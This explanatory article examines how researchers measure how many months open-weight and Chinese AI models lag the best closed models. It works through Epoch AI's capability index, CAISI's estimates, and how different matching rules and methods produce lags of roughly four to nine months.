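# How Many Months Do Open-Weight and Chinese AI Models Trail the Leading Closed Models?

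## What does "months behind" mean, and how is it calculated?

The strongest AI models that anyone can download are weaker than the strongest ones that companies keep on their own servers, and researchers often express the gap in months. If a downloadable model performs as well in June as the best private model did in February, people call it four months behind. Estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from about two to ten months. They differ partly because researchers disagree about how good the models are, but also, to a surprising degree, because they convert test scores into months differently.

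A *closed model*, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, can be used only through its developer's service, usually an app or a programming interface (API). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page defines an *open-weight model* as one whose developer has made its core parameters public. Those parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers the model learned in training, and anyone with enough hardware can download them and run the model. An open-weight model isn't necessarily open-source, because its developer can keep the training data private and forbid commercial use in the license.

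The distinction between open and closed models matters for safety as well as business. Developers of closed models control access partly to prevent harmful uses, as TIME explained in 2024, while people can modify an open model and use it for almost anything. The number of months open models trail is therefore also roughly how long a new level of capability stays under its developer's control.

Researchers compare models using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and a model's score is the share it gets right. The *frontier* of a group of models is the highest capability that any of them has reached by a given date. It jumps when someone releases a new best model and stays flat in between, so a graph of it looks like a staircase. Several oddities in the published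 lags come from that shape.

### Open against closed, Chinese against American

"The gap" can mean the one between open-weight and closed models from any country, or the one between Chinese and American models under any license. People mix the two up.

The leading open-weight models are now also the leading Chinese models, so headlines about China and headlines about open weights are often about the same few models. The best open-weight model has been Chinese since late December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM) have since held the lead. The record-holders overall are closed, and every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a non-profit research organization that tracks AI progress.

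Chinese models are often, but not always, open-weight. Alibaba, for example, offers Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.7-Max only through an API. When Qwen3.7-Max came out on 19 May 2026, it became the best Chinese model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single capability scale. Epoch AI's September 2026 table lists it at 153.55 points and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model when Qwen3.7-Max came out, at 151.00.

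Some open-weight models are American, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 and Meta's Llama series, but since 2025 these have rarely been the best open models. When gpt-oss-120b was released in August 2025, it scored about five points below an open Qwen model from July. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B led the open models with 129.05 points, ahead of the highest-scoring Chinese model, Qwen2-72B, with 125.71.

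Confusing the lag of Chinese models with the lag of open-weight models can lead to large errors. Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. In October 2025, it reported an average lag of three months for open-weight models over nearly the same years. Different methods may explain part of the difference, but for much of the period the two comparisons also used different trailing models.

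The lag used to be longer. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, describes Meta's Llama 2 70B of mid-2023 as the first open model to approach the frontier, but on the ECI it scores almost 13 points below the original GPT-4, which had come out four months earlier. In 2024 an Epoch report put the best open models about a year behind closed ones. Its example was Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. The 2026 ECI scores show the same lag. GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, scores 125.96, and Llama 3.1 405B was the first open-weight model to beat it, on 23 July 2024. Qwen2-72B had fallen a quarter of a point short that June.

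### Score gap and lag

A *lag* is the time between a leader reaching some level of capability and a follower reaching it. A *score gap* is the difference between their scores on the same date. On a graph of scores over time, the lag is the horizontal distance between leader and follower, and the score gap is the vertical distance.

A gap in scores can't be converted into a lag in months without more information. At the start of 2025, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o1 led the best downloadable model it had tested, Microsoft's Phi-4, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems. The two models were released five days apart. The larger gap on MATH Level 5 doesn't mean that the lag was longer in mathematics. To compare the lags, one would have to know when closed models first reached Phi-4's score on each test. If closed models had improved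 very fast in mathematics that autumn, the 29-point gap could correspond to the shorter lag.

Score gaps can also shrink sharply in a day. On the ECI, o1 led the best open-weight model by 9.7 points on 19 January 2025. DeepSeek released R1 the next day, which cut the lead to 3.0 points.

"Months behind" can refer to two kinds of lag. The *backward-looking lag* is how long ago the leading model was last no better than today's best follower. The *forward-looking lag* is how long followers will take to match today's leading model. Only the backward-looking lag can be calculated now, because the other depends on models that haven't been released yet.

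The two measures can give very different results. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the best open-weight model was Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, with 145.81 points. The first closed model to score higher than that was OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April, so the backward-looking lag was 3.7 months. The wait for an open-weight model at GPT-5's level, on the same set of scores, was 8.4 months.

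### One scale for many tests

The percentage score on a single benchmark is a poor measure of a model's ability. An easy test can't separate strong models, because they all score near the maximum (the benchmark is *saturated*), and a very hard test can't separate weak ones. Different models have also taken different tests. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human exams, addresses these problems by estimating the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together.

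In its simplest form each model has one number for ability, θ, and each question has one number for difficulty, b. The chance that the model solves the question is a logistic function of the difference:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, its chance of answering correctly is 50 percent. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73 percent, a second to 88, a third to 95 and a fourth to 98. The first unit adds 23 percentage points and the fourth only three. The same gap in percentage points therefore reflects different differences in ability depending on how high the scores are, and a small gap between two scores in the high nineties may reflect a large one.

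A computer fits the statistical model by searching for the abilities and difficulties that make the actual pattern of right and wrong answers most likely. Suppose model A solves half the questions on an easy test and model B solves half the questions on a hard one. If other models have taken both tests, the computer can use their results to estimate that the hard test's questions are two units more difficult. It will then place B two units above A, even though A and B answered none of the same questions. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change any of the probabilities. Fuller versions give each question a second number for how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones.

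Epoch builds the ECI along these lines from benchmark scores. Lags are easier to measure this way because the closed and open frontiers are in the same unit. However, the method treats capability as a single quantity, so a follower that has caught up in mathematics but fallen further behind in long programming tasks gets one number somewhere in the middle.

### Starting and stopping a clock

The most literal way to measure a lag is with a stopwatch. Pick a score. Start the clock when a closed model first reaches it and stop the clock when an open-weight model does. On an ordinary benchmark an analyst might set a threshold every five percentage points and collect a lag from each, counting a pair of models only once if it accounts for several thresholds. On the ECI, each new closed record makes a natural threshold. These are the clocks that follow from the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026,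 at 30.4 days to the month:

| Closed model that set the record | Release | ECI | First open-weight model to reach it | Release | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.68 | DeepSeek-R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 4.3 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.83 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 25 Jul 2025 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 Mar 2025 | 145.07 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 25 Jul 2025 | 4.0 |
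| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.27 | Kimi K2.5 | 27 Jan 2026 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 148.13 | Kimi K2.5 | 27 Jan 2026 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | Kimi K2.6 | 20 Apr 2026 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.21 | Kimi K2.6 | 20 Apr 2026 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.45 | none by 28 May 2026 | | 6.3 and running |

The lags vary because both frontiers advance in steps. Kimi K2.6 reached two performance levels on the same day, but closed models had reached one of them two months before the other, so the two lags differ by two months.

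The lag also depends heavily on the choice of threshold. At 150 points, it is measured from GPT-5 to Kimi K2.6, which is 8.4 months. At 151, it is measured from Gemini 3 Pro, because no earlier closed model had scored above 150.21. Kimi K2.6 is still the open model that reaches the threshold, so the lag is 5.0 months. Raising the threshold by one point therefore shortens the lag by more than three months. Analysts who use this method try to average over many thresholds to reduce this sensitivity.

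Averaging only the finished lags makes followers look as if they are speeding up, because short lags finish first and recent averages leave out the longer ones. For example, three models set closed records in the first half of 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro. By 28 July 2025, followers had matched only Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the average lag would have been 4.0 months. The lags for o3 and o3-pro eventually reached 9.4 and 7.6 months, making the true average 7.0 months.

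Statisticians call this problem right-censoring. Leaving out the unfinished lags biases the average down, and so does counting them at their current length. In the example, the lags for o3 and o3-pro had reached 3.4 and 1.6 months on 28 July, and including them would have given an average of 3.0, even further below the true figure. One remedy is to date each lag by the open-weight model that ended it instead of the closed model that began it. Every lag that ended in April 2026 is complete, so an analyst can compare that month fairly with April 2025. But the average then covers only gaps that open-weight models have just closed, so it leaves out the gap to Gemini 3 Pro, whose level no open-weight model had reached.

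A second bias comes from the number of models tested. Every score contains some luck, so the more models testers run from a group, the more likely it is that one crosses a threshold early by luck. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, which tends to make the measured crossing date for closed models too early and the estimated lag too long.

Suppose testers run five closed models of equal ability and two open-weight models of equal ability, and luck shifts each score with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the top closed score will be 2.3 points above that model's true level, and the top open-weight score will be 1.1 points above. If scores rise 14 points a year, the extra 1.2 points add about one month to the measured lag without reflecting any difference in capability.

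Missing tests can cause the same problem. If nobody tests the open-weight model that would have crossed a threshold first, the measured lag keeps growing until the next model crosses it. Epoch AI's May 2026 table listed DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released that April, without a score. By September it had a score of 149.24, which was too low to shorten any measured lag but could easily have been high enough.

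The lag also depends on the start date. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, but the same table lists its publication date as 20 December 2024, and counting from then would add almost four months to the lag behind o3.

### Looking back from the best follower

Another method is to take today's best follower and find the last date when the best closed model scored no higher. This is equivalent to using the follower's own score as the threshold. It gives the backward-looking lag directly, and no clock is still running because the follower has already reached that score.

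The lag can also vary widely with the capability level at which it is measured. Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4 16 months after GPT-4's release. But the closed frontier had risen only about three points on the ECI in that time, up to May 2024, so the first open model to beat GPT-4 also beat nearly every other model. It scored 129.05, just ahead of GPT-4o, which was ten weeks old, and behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130.00 and was 33 days old. Epoch AI's early test runs on GPQA Diamond ranked the three models in the same order, with 51 percent correct for Llama, 49 for GPT-4o and 56 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Measured back from Llama 3.1 405B's release day, the lag was therefore one month. Both figures are correct, because the 16 months measure how long it took for an open model to match GPT-4, while the one month measures how far the best open model trailed the closed frontier when it was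 released.

The backward-looking lag drops when someone releases a better follower, then grows by one day every day until the next such release. A new release from the leader never shortens it. The result therefore depends on which days the lag is measured. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks open models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks, measures the lag once for each record-setting open model, against the earliest closed model with the same index score. Its lags range from 2.2 to 9.8 months, each measured on the follower's release day, when the lag is shortest.

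Epoch AI calculates the gap for each day in a period and averages the results, so the long stretches between releases count. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, its researchers draw random samples from the benchmark results, refit the index to each sample, and count an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. This rule is generous to open-weight models, since one can score lower in 95 percent of the samples and still count as having caught up. For January to May 2026, it gives an average gap of four months, compared with six months under a strict comparison of scores.

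The lag also depends on whether the followers are open-weight or Chinese models. On 19 May 2026, by the September scores and without any allowance for ties, open-weight models were 6.0 months behind, based on Kimi K2.6. The Chinese lag was 5.2 months, because Alibaba's closed Qwen3.7-Max, released that day, passed Gemini 3 Pro.

### Trend lines and rates of progress

Staircases are awkward, so some analysts smooth them. They draw a straight line through the record scores of the leaders, another through those of the followers, and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. If the leaders' line is a₁ + b₁t and the followers' line is a₂ + b₂t, with t for time, then the lag at a score s is

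lag(s) = (s − a₂)/b₂ − (s − a₁)/b₁

When both groups improve at the same rate b, this simplifies to (a₁ − a₂)/b, and the lag is the same at every capability level. When the rates differ, the lag varies with capability. For example, if the leaders gain 14 points a year and the followers 12, the lag grows by a month for every seven points of capability, so a reported lag has to specify the level at which it was measured. The estimate is stable because no single release can move the lines much, but it depends on where each line begins and on the assumption that progress is steady.

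The shortest method needs only one line, or just its slope. Take the score gap and divide it by the leaders' yearly progress:

lag in months = 12 × score gap ÷ points per year

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rate for models without this ability was 6 points a year. A six-point gap therefore equals about five months at the newer rate and a year at the older one. Anyone using this method has to choose which rate to apply, and near a change in rate that choice can affect the result more than anything else.

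The division gives the time leaders take to cover the distance. Followers may take more or less time, depending on their own speed, which the formula doesn't include.

### Kimi K2.6, worked through

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. The following month, Epoch AI gave it 151.60 points, more than any other open-weight model but fewer than the leading closed models.

The closed frontier first rose above 151.60 on 18 November 2025, when Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro with 153.45 points. The previous best closed model, GPT-5 Pro, had 150.21. Gemini 3 Pro came out 153 days before Kimi K2.6, so the backward-looking lag was 5.0 months. The lag might have been shorter under the 5 percent rule. If Kimi K2.6 had counted as level with Gemini 3 Pro, the next closed record to consider would have been the one set on 11 December, 4.3 months before Kimi K2.6's release.

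The lag is different when measured from GPT-5, which was released on 7 August 2025 and scored 150.00 points. Kimi K2.6 was the first open-weight model to pass that score, 256 days (8.4 months) later. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 had come within 0.06 points of it on 7 April 2026, scoring 149.94.

Dividing the score gap by the rate of progress, 14 points a year, gives a third figure for the lag. On 20 April the leader was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.73, which was 6.13 points ahead of Kimi K2.6, so the lag was 5.3 months. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.35. This raised the gap to 7.75 points and the lag to 6.6 months, although Kimi K2.6 had not changed.

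The scores later changed, because Epoch refits the index as new results come in. In the Epoch AI table of September 2026, Kimi K2.6 has 151.00 points and GLM-5.1 has 150.85. GLM-5.1 is now the first open-weight model to have passed GPT-5, so the lag is measured to 7 April instead of 20 April. The same revision raised the scores of that spring's leaders, to 158.55 for GPT-5.4 Pro and 161.71 for GPT-5.5 Pro. The September data include a trend line for the leaders, so a simple version of the trend method can compare a single follower with that line. The line stood at 151.0 around 31 August 2025, which is 7.6 months before Kimi K2.6.

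| Method | Compared with | Lag in months, May 2026 scores | Lag in months, September 2026 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking back from Kimi K2.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Clock at GPT-5's level | GPT-5 | 8.4 | 8.0 (stopped by GLM-5.1) |
| Distance to the leaders' trend line | line at 151.0 points | – | 7.6 |
| Score gap ÷ 14 points a year, on 20 April | GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Score gap ÷ 14 points a year, on 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.6 | 9.2 |

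Estimates of how far one model trailed on one index therefore ranged from five to nine months within a single week. The look-back figure held steady through the revision because it depends only on the order of a few models. It stays at 5.0 months as long as Kimi K2.6 ranks between GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, so it does not show how far the leaders have advanced since. The figure calculated by division immediately reflects every new closed release, but also every small change in the scores of the two models involved.

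The scores also have large uncertainty ranges. In May, the range was 148.44 to 159.28 for Kimi K2.6 and 146.38 to 157.62 for GPT-5, so it was far from certain which model was ahead. The 0.06-point gap that kept GLM-5.1 from counting as having caught up was even less certain.

Published averages show the same mismatch. Epoch AI reported a lag of four months and a score gap of eight points for the first five months of 2026. At 14 points a year, an eight-point gap would equal nearly seven months. Most of the discrepancy comes from the allowance for ties, which shortens the lag but doesn't change the score gap. Under the strict comparison, the lag is six months, which roughly agrees with the score gap.

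## What lag does Epoch AI find?

Epoch AI has published three average lags based on the ECI: three and four months for open-weight models, and seven months for Chinese models. Most of the difference between three and seven months comes from how close a follower's score must be to the leader's to count as having caught up, rather than from anything specific to China.

| Followers | Window | Average lag in months | Average score gap | A follower has caught up when |
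|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5, rounded to 3 in the headline (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) | 7 points (0 to 14) | the difference in scores isn't statistically significant |
| Open-weight | 1 January to 28 May 2026 | 4 | 8 points (7 to 11) | it scores higher in at least 5% of resamples |
| Chinese | 2023 to about December 2025 | 7 (range 4 to 14) | – | it is within one point |

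### How the index works

The index began with *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Overview* gave the number of benchmarks as 41 in June 2026, and its *Included benchmarks* now lists 59, with ECI scores for 264 models. Epoch runs 13 of the 59 itself, including GPQA Diamond and the research-level mathematics test FrontierMath. It takes another 32 from leaderboards that other groups maintain, and relies on scores reported by developers for the remaining 14. Those 14 are mostly older tests, such as MMLU and WinoGrande, which are more useful for placing models from 2023 than models from 2026.

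Before any fitting, Epoch rescales the benchmark scores so that 0 is the score expected from guessing and 100 is the best achievable score. On a multiple-choice test with four options, where guessing earns 25 percent, a raw score of 70 becomes 60. Epoch also adjusts the top of the scale for known errors in a benchmark, such as the 43 percent error rate on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath's first version. If a model has taken a test at several settings, Epoch counts only its highest score. It excludes models with fewer than four scores.

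The formula is the IRT curve with a slope added:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. By the formula, an eight-point gap between an open model at 150 ECI points and a closed model at 158 corresponds to expected scores of roughly 59 and 73 percent on WeirdML, and 72 and 93 percent on ARC-AGI.

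Ordinary IRT uses right and wrong answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues instead used each model's average score on a whole benchmark, because question-level results often aren't available. One drawback is that the benchmarks' weights become somewhat arbitrary. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty makes it count twice, even though no model has answered any new questions.

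The estimates of October 2025 and May 2026 used least squares to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the expected scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes this as the previous method. The current method is Bayesian. It starts from wide, flat assumptions about capability and difficulty and produces a range of plausible values for each model, whose mean becomes the ECI. Neither method uses release dates or computing power, so neither assumes that the frontier rises steadily.

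The fit doesn't determine the scale's zero point or unit size, so Epoch fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Ho and colleagues scored those models at 1.81 and 2.65 in raw units, so 0.84 raw units equal 20 points. Their estimate of frontier progress, 0.55 raw units a year, converts to about 13 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch later found for reasoning models.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges were about 11 points wide for leading models, and even GPT-5 had one, although its score was fixed at 150. Much of that width came from the whole scale shifting between refits. In Epoch AI's September table, neither anchor has a range, and the other ranges describe a model's position relative to the anchors. Kimi K2.6's range is 149.4 to 152.6, and Gemini 3 Pro's is 151.3 to 155.1. These ranges still overlap, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring two points higher.

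### The May 2026 estimate, day by day

The May figure is a backward-looking lag averaged over the 148 days from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model with older leaders under the 5 percent rule, which counts the open model as level with a leader if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of refits. Each refit uses benchmark scores sampled with replacement from the real set, so some scores repeat and about a third are left out.

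Comparing both models within the same refit cancels out any movement they share. If a refit raises all the top models by three points, the difference between any two stays the same, so two models can differ significantly even when their ranges overlap heavily.

Without the 5 percent rule, the average lag is six months instead of four. The table below uses the published May scores to show where the difference arises. The strict columns count the lag from the first closed model that outscored the best open-weight model. The last two columns approximate the 5 percent rule with a flat two-point allowance.

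| Dates in 2026 | Best open-weight model | First closed model above it | Lag in months | First closed model more than 2 points above it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 26 January | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.46) | o3, April 2025 | 8.6 to 9.4 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 4.8 to 5.7 |
| 27 January to 19 April | Kimi K2.5 (148.22), then GLM-5.1 (149.94) | GPT-5, August 2025 | 5.7 to 8.4 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 2.3 to 5.0 |
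| 20 April to 28 May | Kimi K2.6 (151.60) | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 to 6.3 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 4.3 to 5.5 |
| Average of all days | | | 7.0 | | 4.3 |

The strict average here is 7.0 months, somewhat more than Epoch's six, and the published description of the method doesn't account for the difference. The average falls to 6.4 months with an allowance of one point and to 3.8 with three points. The big drop is between one point and two, because a two-point allowance counts Kimi K2.5 as matching GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, and Kimi K2.6 as matching Gemini 3 Pro. So the four-month figure depends on treating a few models as tied with closed models that scored nearly two points higher.

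### Why wide intervals shorten the lag

Suppose an open-weight model scores g points below an older leader, and the difference between them varies across refits with a standard deviation of s. If the variation is roughly normal, the open-weight model wins at least 5 percent of the refits whenever

g ≤ 1.645 × s

When s is 1 point, the follower can be 1.6 points short and still count as level. At 14 points of progress a year, that equals 1.4 months. When s is 2 points, the follower can be 3.3 points short, which equals 2.8 months. Noisier measurement therefore shortens the reported lag even if the models haven't changed, so running more tests on both models would tend to lengthen it.

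Under the 5 percent rule, a model with a very uncertain score can count as level with GPT-5 when a higher-scoring model does not. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is an example, although it was never in the open-weight estimate because it is closed. In Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, it has 143.82 points, with a 90 percent range of 140.5 to 157.8. Alibaba's open Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking has 144.77 points, with a range of 142.7 to 147.6. GPT-5 has exactly 150. Qwen3-Max would count as level with GPT-5 because more than 5 percent of its plausible values lie above 150, while the open model would not because less than 5 percent of its values do.

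The rule still has a justification. With scores this uncertain, requiring a strictly higher number treats differences as small as the 0.06 points between GLM-5.1 and GPT-5 as meaningful. But the rule always resolves the uncertainty in the follower's favor. Requiring followers to be significantly *better* before they counted as level would be just as defensible statistically, and it would give a lag well above six months. Four months is best read as the shortest average lag compatible with the data at the 5 percent level, and the strict figure as the central estimate.

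### The October 2025 estimate

Epoch AI used an earlier version of the procedure in October 2025. It measured how long open-weight models took to reach each ECI level, then averaged over those levels instead of over days. It also treated statistically insignificant differences as ties. DeepSeek-V2, for instance, scored 125 points to GPT-4's 126, so it counted as having caught up after about 14 months.

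The gap has varied widely around its average. After Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, Epoch rated it on a par with the leading closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the gap was zero until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. By October 2025 the gap looked large again, partly because some newer open-weight models had not been scored. The best open-weight model with a score was DeepSeek's May update to R1, at 139.63, more than ten points behind GPT-5. Epoch warned that newer models such as gpt-oss-120b probably did better. The open Qwen model from July, also unscored at the time, later turned out to be only about five points behind GPT-5.

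Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the change from three months to four as a slight widening. But the two figures come from different procedures, and four months is within the October interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

### Why the Chinese figure is seven

To compare the United States and China, Epoch AI used the models that set a new record for their country. It excluded the first from each country, LLaMA-65B and Baichuan1-7B, because neither was likely to have been at the true frontier. For each day, it took the best Chinese model and measured the time since the leading American model was last no better. It treated scores within one point of each other as equal. By this measure, a Chinese model first reached GPT-4's level in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release, and none had passed o3 when Epoch made the comparison.

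The time window can't explain much of the difference between the Chinese and open-weight figures, because both start in 2023 and the Chinese data run only about two months longer. Averaging over days instead of capability levels also makes little difference. On the September 2026 scores, with strict matching, the open-weight lag from GPT-4's release to October 2025 averages 6.2 months by days and 6.3 months by levels.

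That leaves the choice of followers and the matching rule. The same scores can separate the two, by running one procedure on both groups. These are the average daily lags from July 2023, when both groups had models with scores, to the end of October 2025:

| Matching rule | Open-weight lag in months | Chinese lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Follower must score strictly higher | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Within one point counts as level | 5.6 | 5.9 |

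Including American open-weight models changes the lag by about a month at most. Llama 3.1 405B's lead over the best Chinese model in the summer of 2024 lasted about two months, until Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B, which matched its score. Earlier Llama models don't shorten the lag because they and their Chinese rivals all scored below GPT-4, so the lag for both groups was counted from the same day in March 2023.

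The rule for deciding when an open-weight model has matched a closed one has a much larger effect on the estimated lag. Strict matching gives a lag of more than six months for a period in which Epoch's significance test gave 3.5 months. The test was especially loose in the early years, when the index had fewer informative scores. Even in the September 2026 table, GPT-4's range is 120.8 to 130.1 points, so a model several points weaker could count as its equal.

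Epoch's shortest lag for Chinese models, four months, is puzzling. When DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, it scored higher than every American model released before o1, which was 34 days old. The procedure as described should therefore have given a lag of about one month. But R1 came out 4.3 months after o1-mini, the top-scoring American model before o1, so Epoch may have counted from the release of the model that was matched instead of from the day a better one replaced it. That would lengthen the average and could account for the remaining month between 5.9 and seven.

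Epoch says the Chinese gap closely resembles the gap between open and closed models, and the scores show this when both gaps are measured the same way.

### Two reasons the lag may be too short

Epoch AI names two limitations of the May estimate, and both suggest the true gap is larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers optimize harder for the public ones. The index also covers only models with enough public results, so it can miss the strongest models from leading closed labs, which sometimes hold them back for safety or commercial reasons.

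The second limitation affects the score gap more than the lag. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 without a general release, and it had no ECI score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated its score at 161 points by converting Anthropic's own index. That would have raised the lead over the best open-weight model that day from about eight points to ten. The backward-looking lag would have stayed the same, because an unreleased model changes it only if it reached the follower's level before any released model did.

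Both concerns apply equally to the strict figure and the four-month figure. Neither has an estimated size, so they can't be added to either figure as a fixed number of months.

### After May 2026

Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Epoch had no ECI score for it at first, so scaling01 calculated one from the available benchmark results and got 155.5, with a 90 percent interval of 153.9 to 158.2. That score falls between those of GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March, which implies a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Trend lines through each country's record-setting models gave a lag of 6.1 months.

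Epoch AI's September table gives Kimi K3 157.33 points, almost two more than the blogger's estimate. That score still falls between those of the same two American models, so the lag is still 4.4 to 5.3 months. Kimi K3 trails Epoch's trend line for the leaders by 5.1 months. The best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one abruptly halved, from 10.5 points to 5.2.

Averaging over a longer window reduces the effect of that one release. For June to August 2026, the average lag in the strict daily comparison is 6.1 months, compared with 6.7 months for January to May on the same September scores. Open-weight models were almost eight months behind by mid-July. At the end of August, Kimi K3 was still the closest follower, and the lag had grown back to 5.9 months.

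The four-month estimate is still Epoch AI's latest overall figure. Epoch last added to its list of work on open models on 29 October 2026, and the newer results there cover only particular skills, including a six-to-seven-month lag in cyberattack capabilities.

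## Why does the US government's testing centre find a longer lag?

For spring 2026, the US government estimated a lag twice as long as Epoch AI did. The government's estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and tests both American and Chinese models. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April, was about eight months behind the American frontier and roughly as capable as GPT-5.

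The two organizations disagree less than their estimates of four and eight months suggest. V4 Pro also ranks just below GPT-5 on Epoch's index. Epoch's average lag is shorter mainly because Epoch counts near misses as ties and tracks the best open-weight model at any given time, which by late April was Kimi K2.6.

### From tasks to a score

CAISI runs the tests itself and records which individual tasks each model solves. It then fits the simplest form of IRT, without the benchmark slopes that Epoch uses. Its data are more detailed than Epoch's benchmark averages but cover far fewer tests and models, with 16 benchmarks and 35 models in the May chart.

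V4 Pro was tested on nine of the 16 benchmarks, which cover five domains: cyberattack skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI gives each domain the same weight and splits it equally among the domain's benchmarks, so a benchmark counts for more when its domain has fewer of them. V4 Pro was tested on three mathematics benchmarks but only one in abstract reasoning, a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, which can count as much as the three mathematics benchmarks together.

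CAISI says it committed to the benchmark suite before seeing the results. It also ran every model in the same agent program, which lets a model use tools over many steps, and gave each the same budget of tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write. The budget was a million weighted tokens on the longer agent tasks and half a million on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The weighting counts output tokens in full and input tokens at a fraction.

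The last step is to draw trend lines. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the rules for the July version. A model belongs to its country's frontier if its estimated ability is higher than that of every earlier model from that country, and CAISI fits a straight line to the frontier models from o1 onward. On the May chart, the American frontier led the Chinese one by roughly eight months. The simpler comparison gives a similar figure, since GPT-5 was about eight months old when DeepSeek released V4 Pro.

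### What 460 points mean

CAISI reports ability on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. What the points measure is odds, the chance of solving a task divided by the chance of failing it. An extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, and an extra 200 roughly triples them. For two models that are d points apart:

ratio of their odds = 10^(d/400)

In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro has about a 7 percent chance.

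| Chance that GPT-5.5 solves the task | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 7% |
| 90% | 67% | 39% |
| 99% | 96% | 88% |

Two models separated by the same 460 points can have very different success rates or nearly equal ones, depending on how difficult the task is. The overall score also averages very different skills. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, although it was 199 points behind overall.

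The match with GPT-5 gives a rough rate for converting points into months, though the rate isn't fixed. If GPT-5 also scored near 800, the American frontier rose about 460 points in the eight and a half months to GPT-5.5's release, or 54 points a month. V4 Pro's 95 percent margin of error is 28 points either way, which is about half a month at that rate. Luck on the tasks therefore can't explain much of the difference between CAISI's estimate and Epoch's.

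### The evaluations before and after

CAISI's first reports on Chinese models compared scores without converting them into months. In September 2025 it ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

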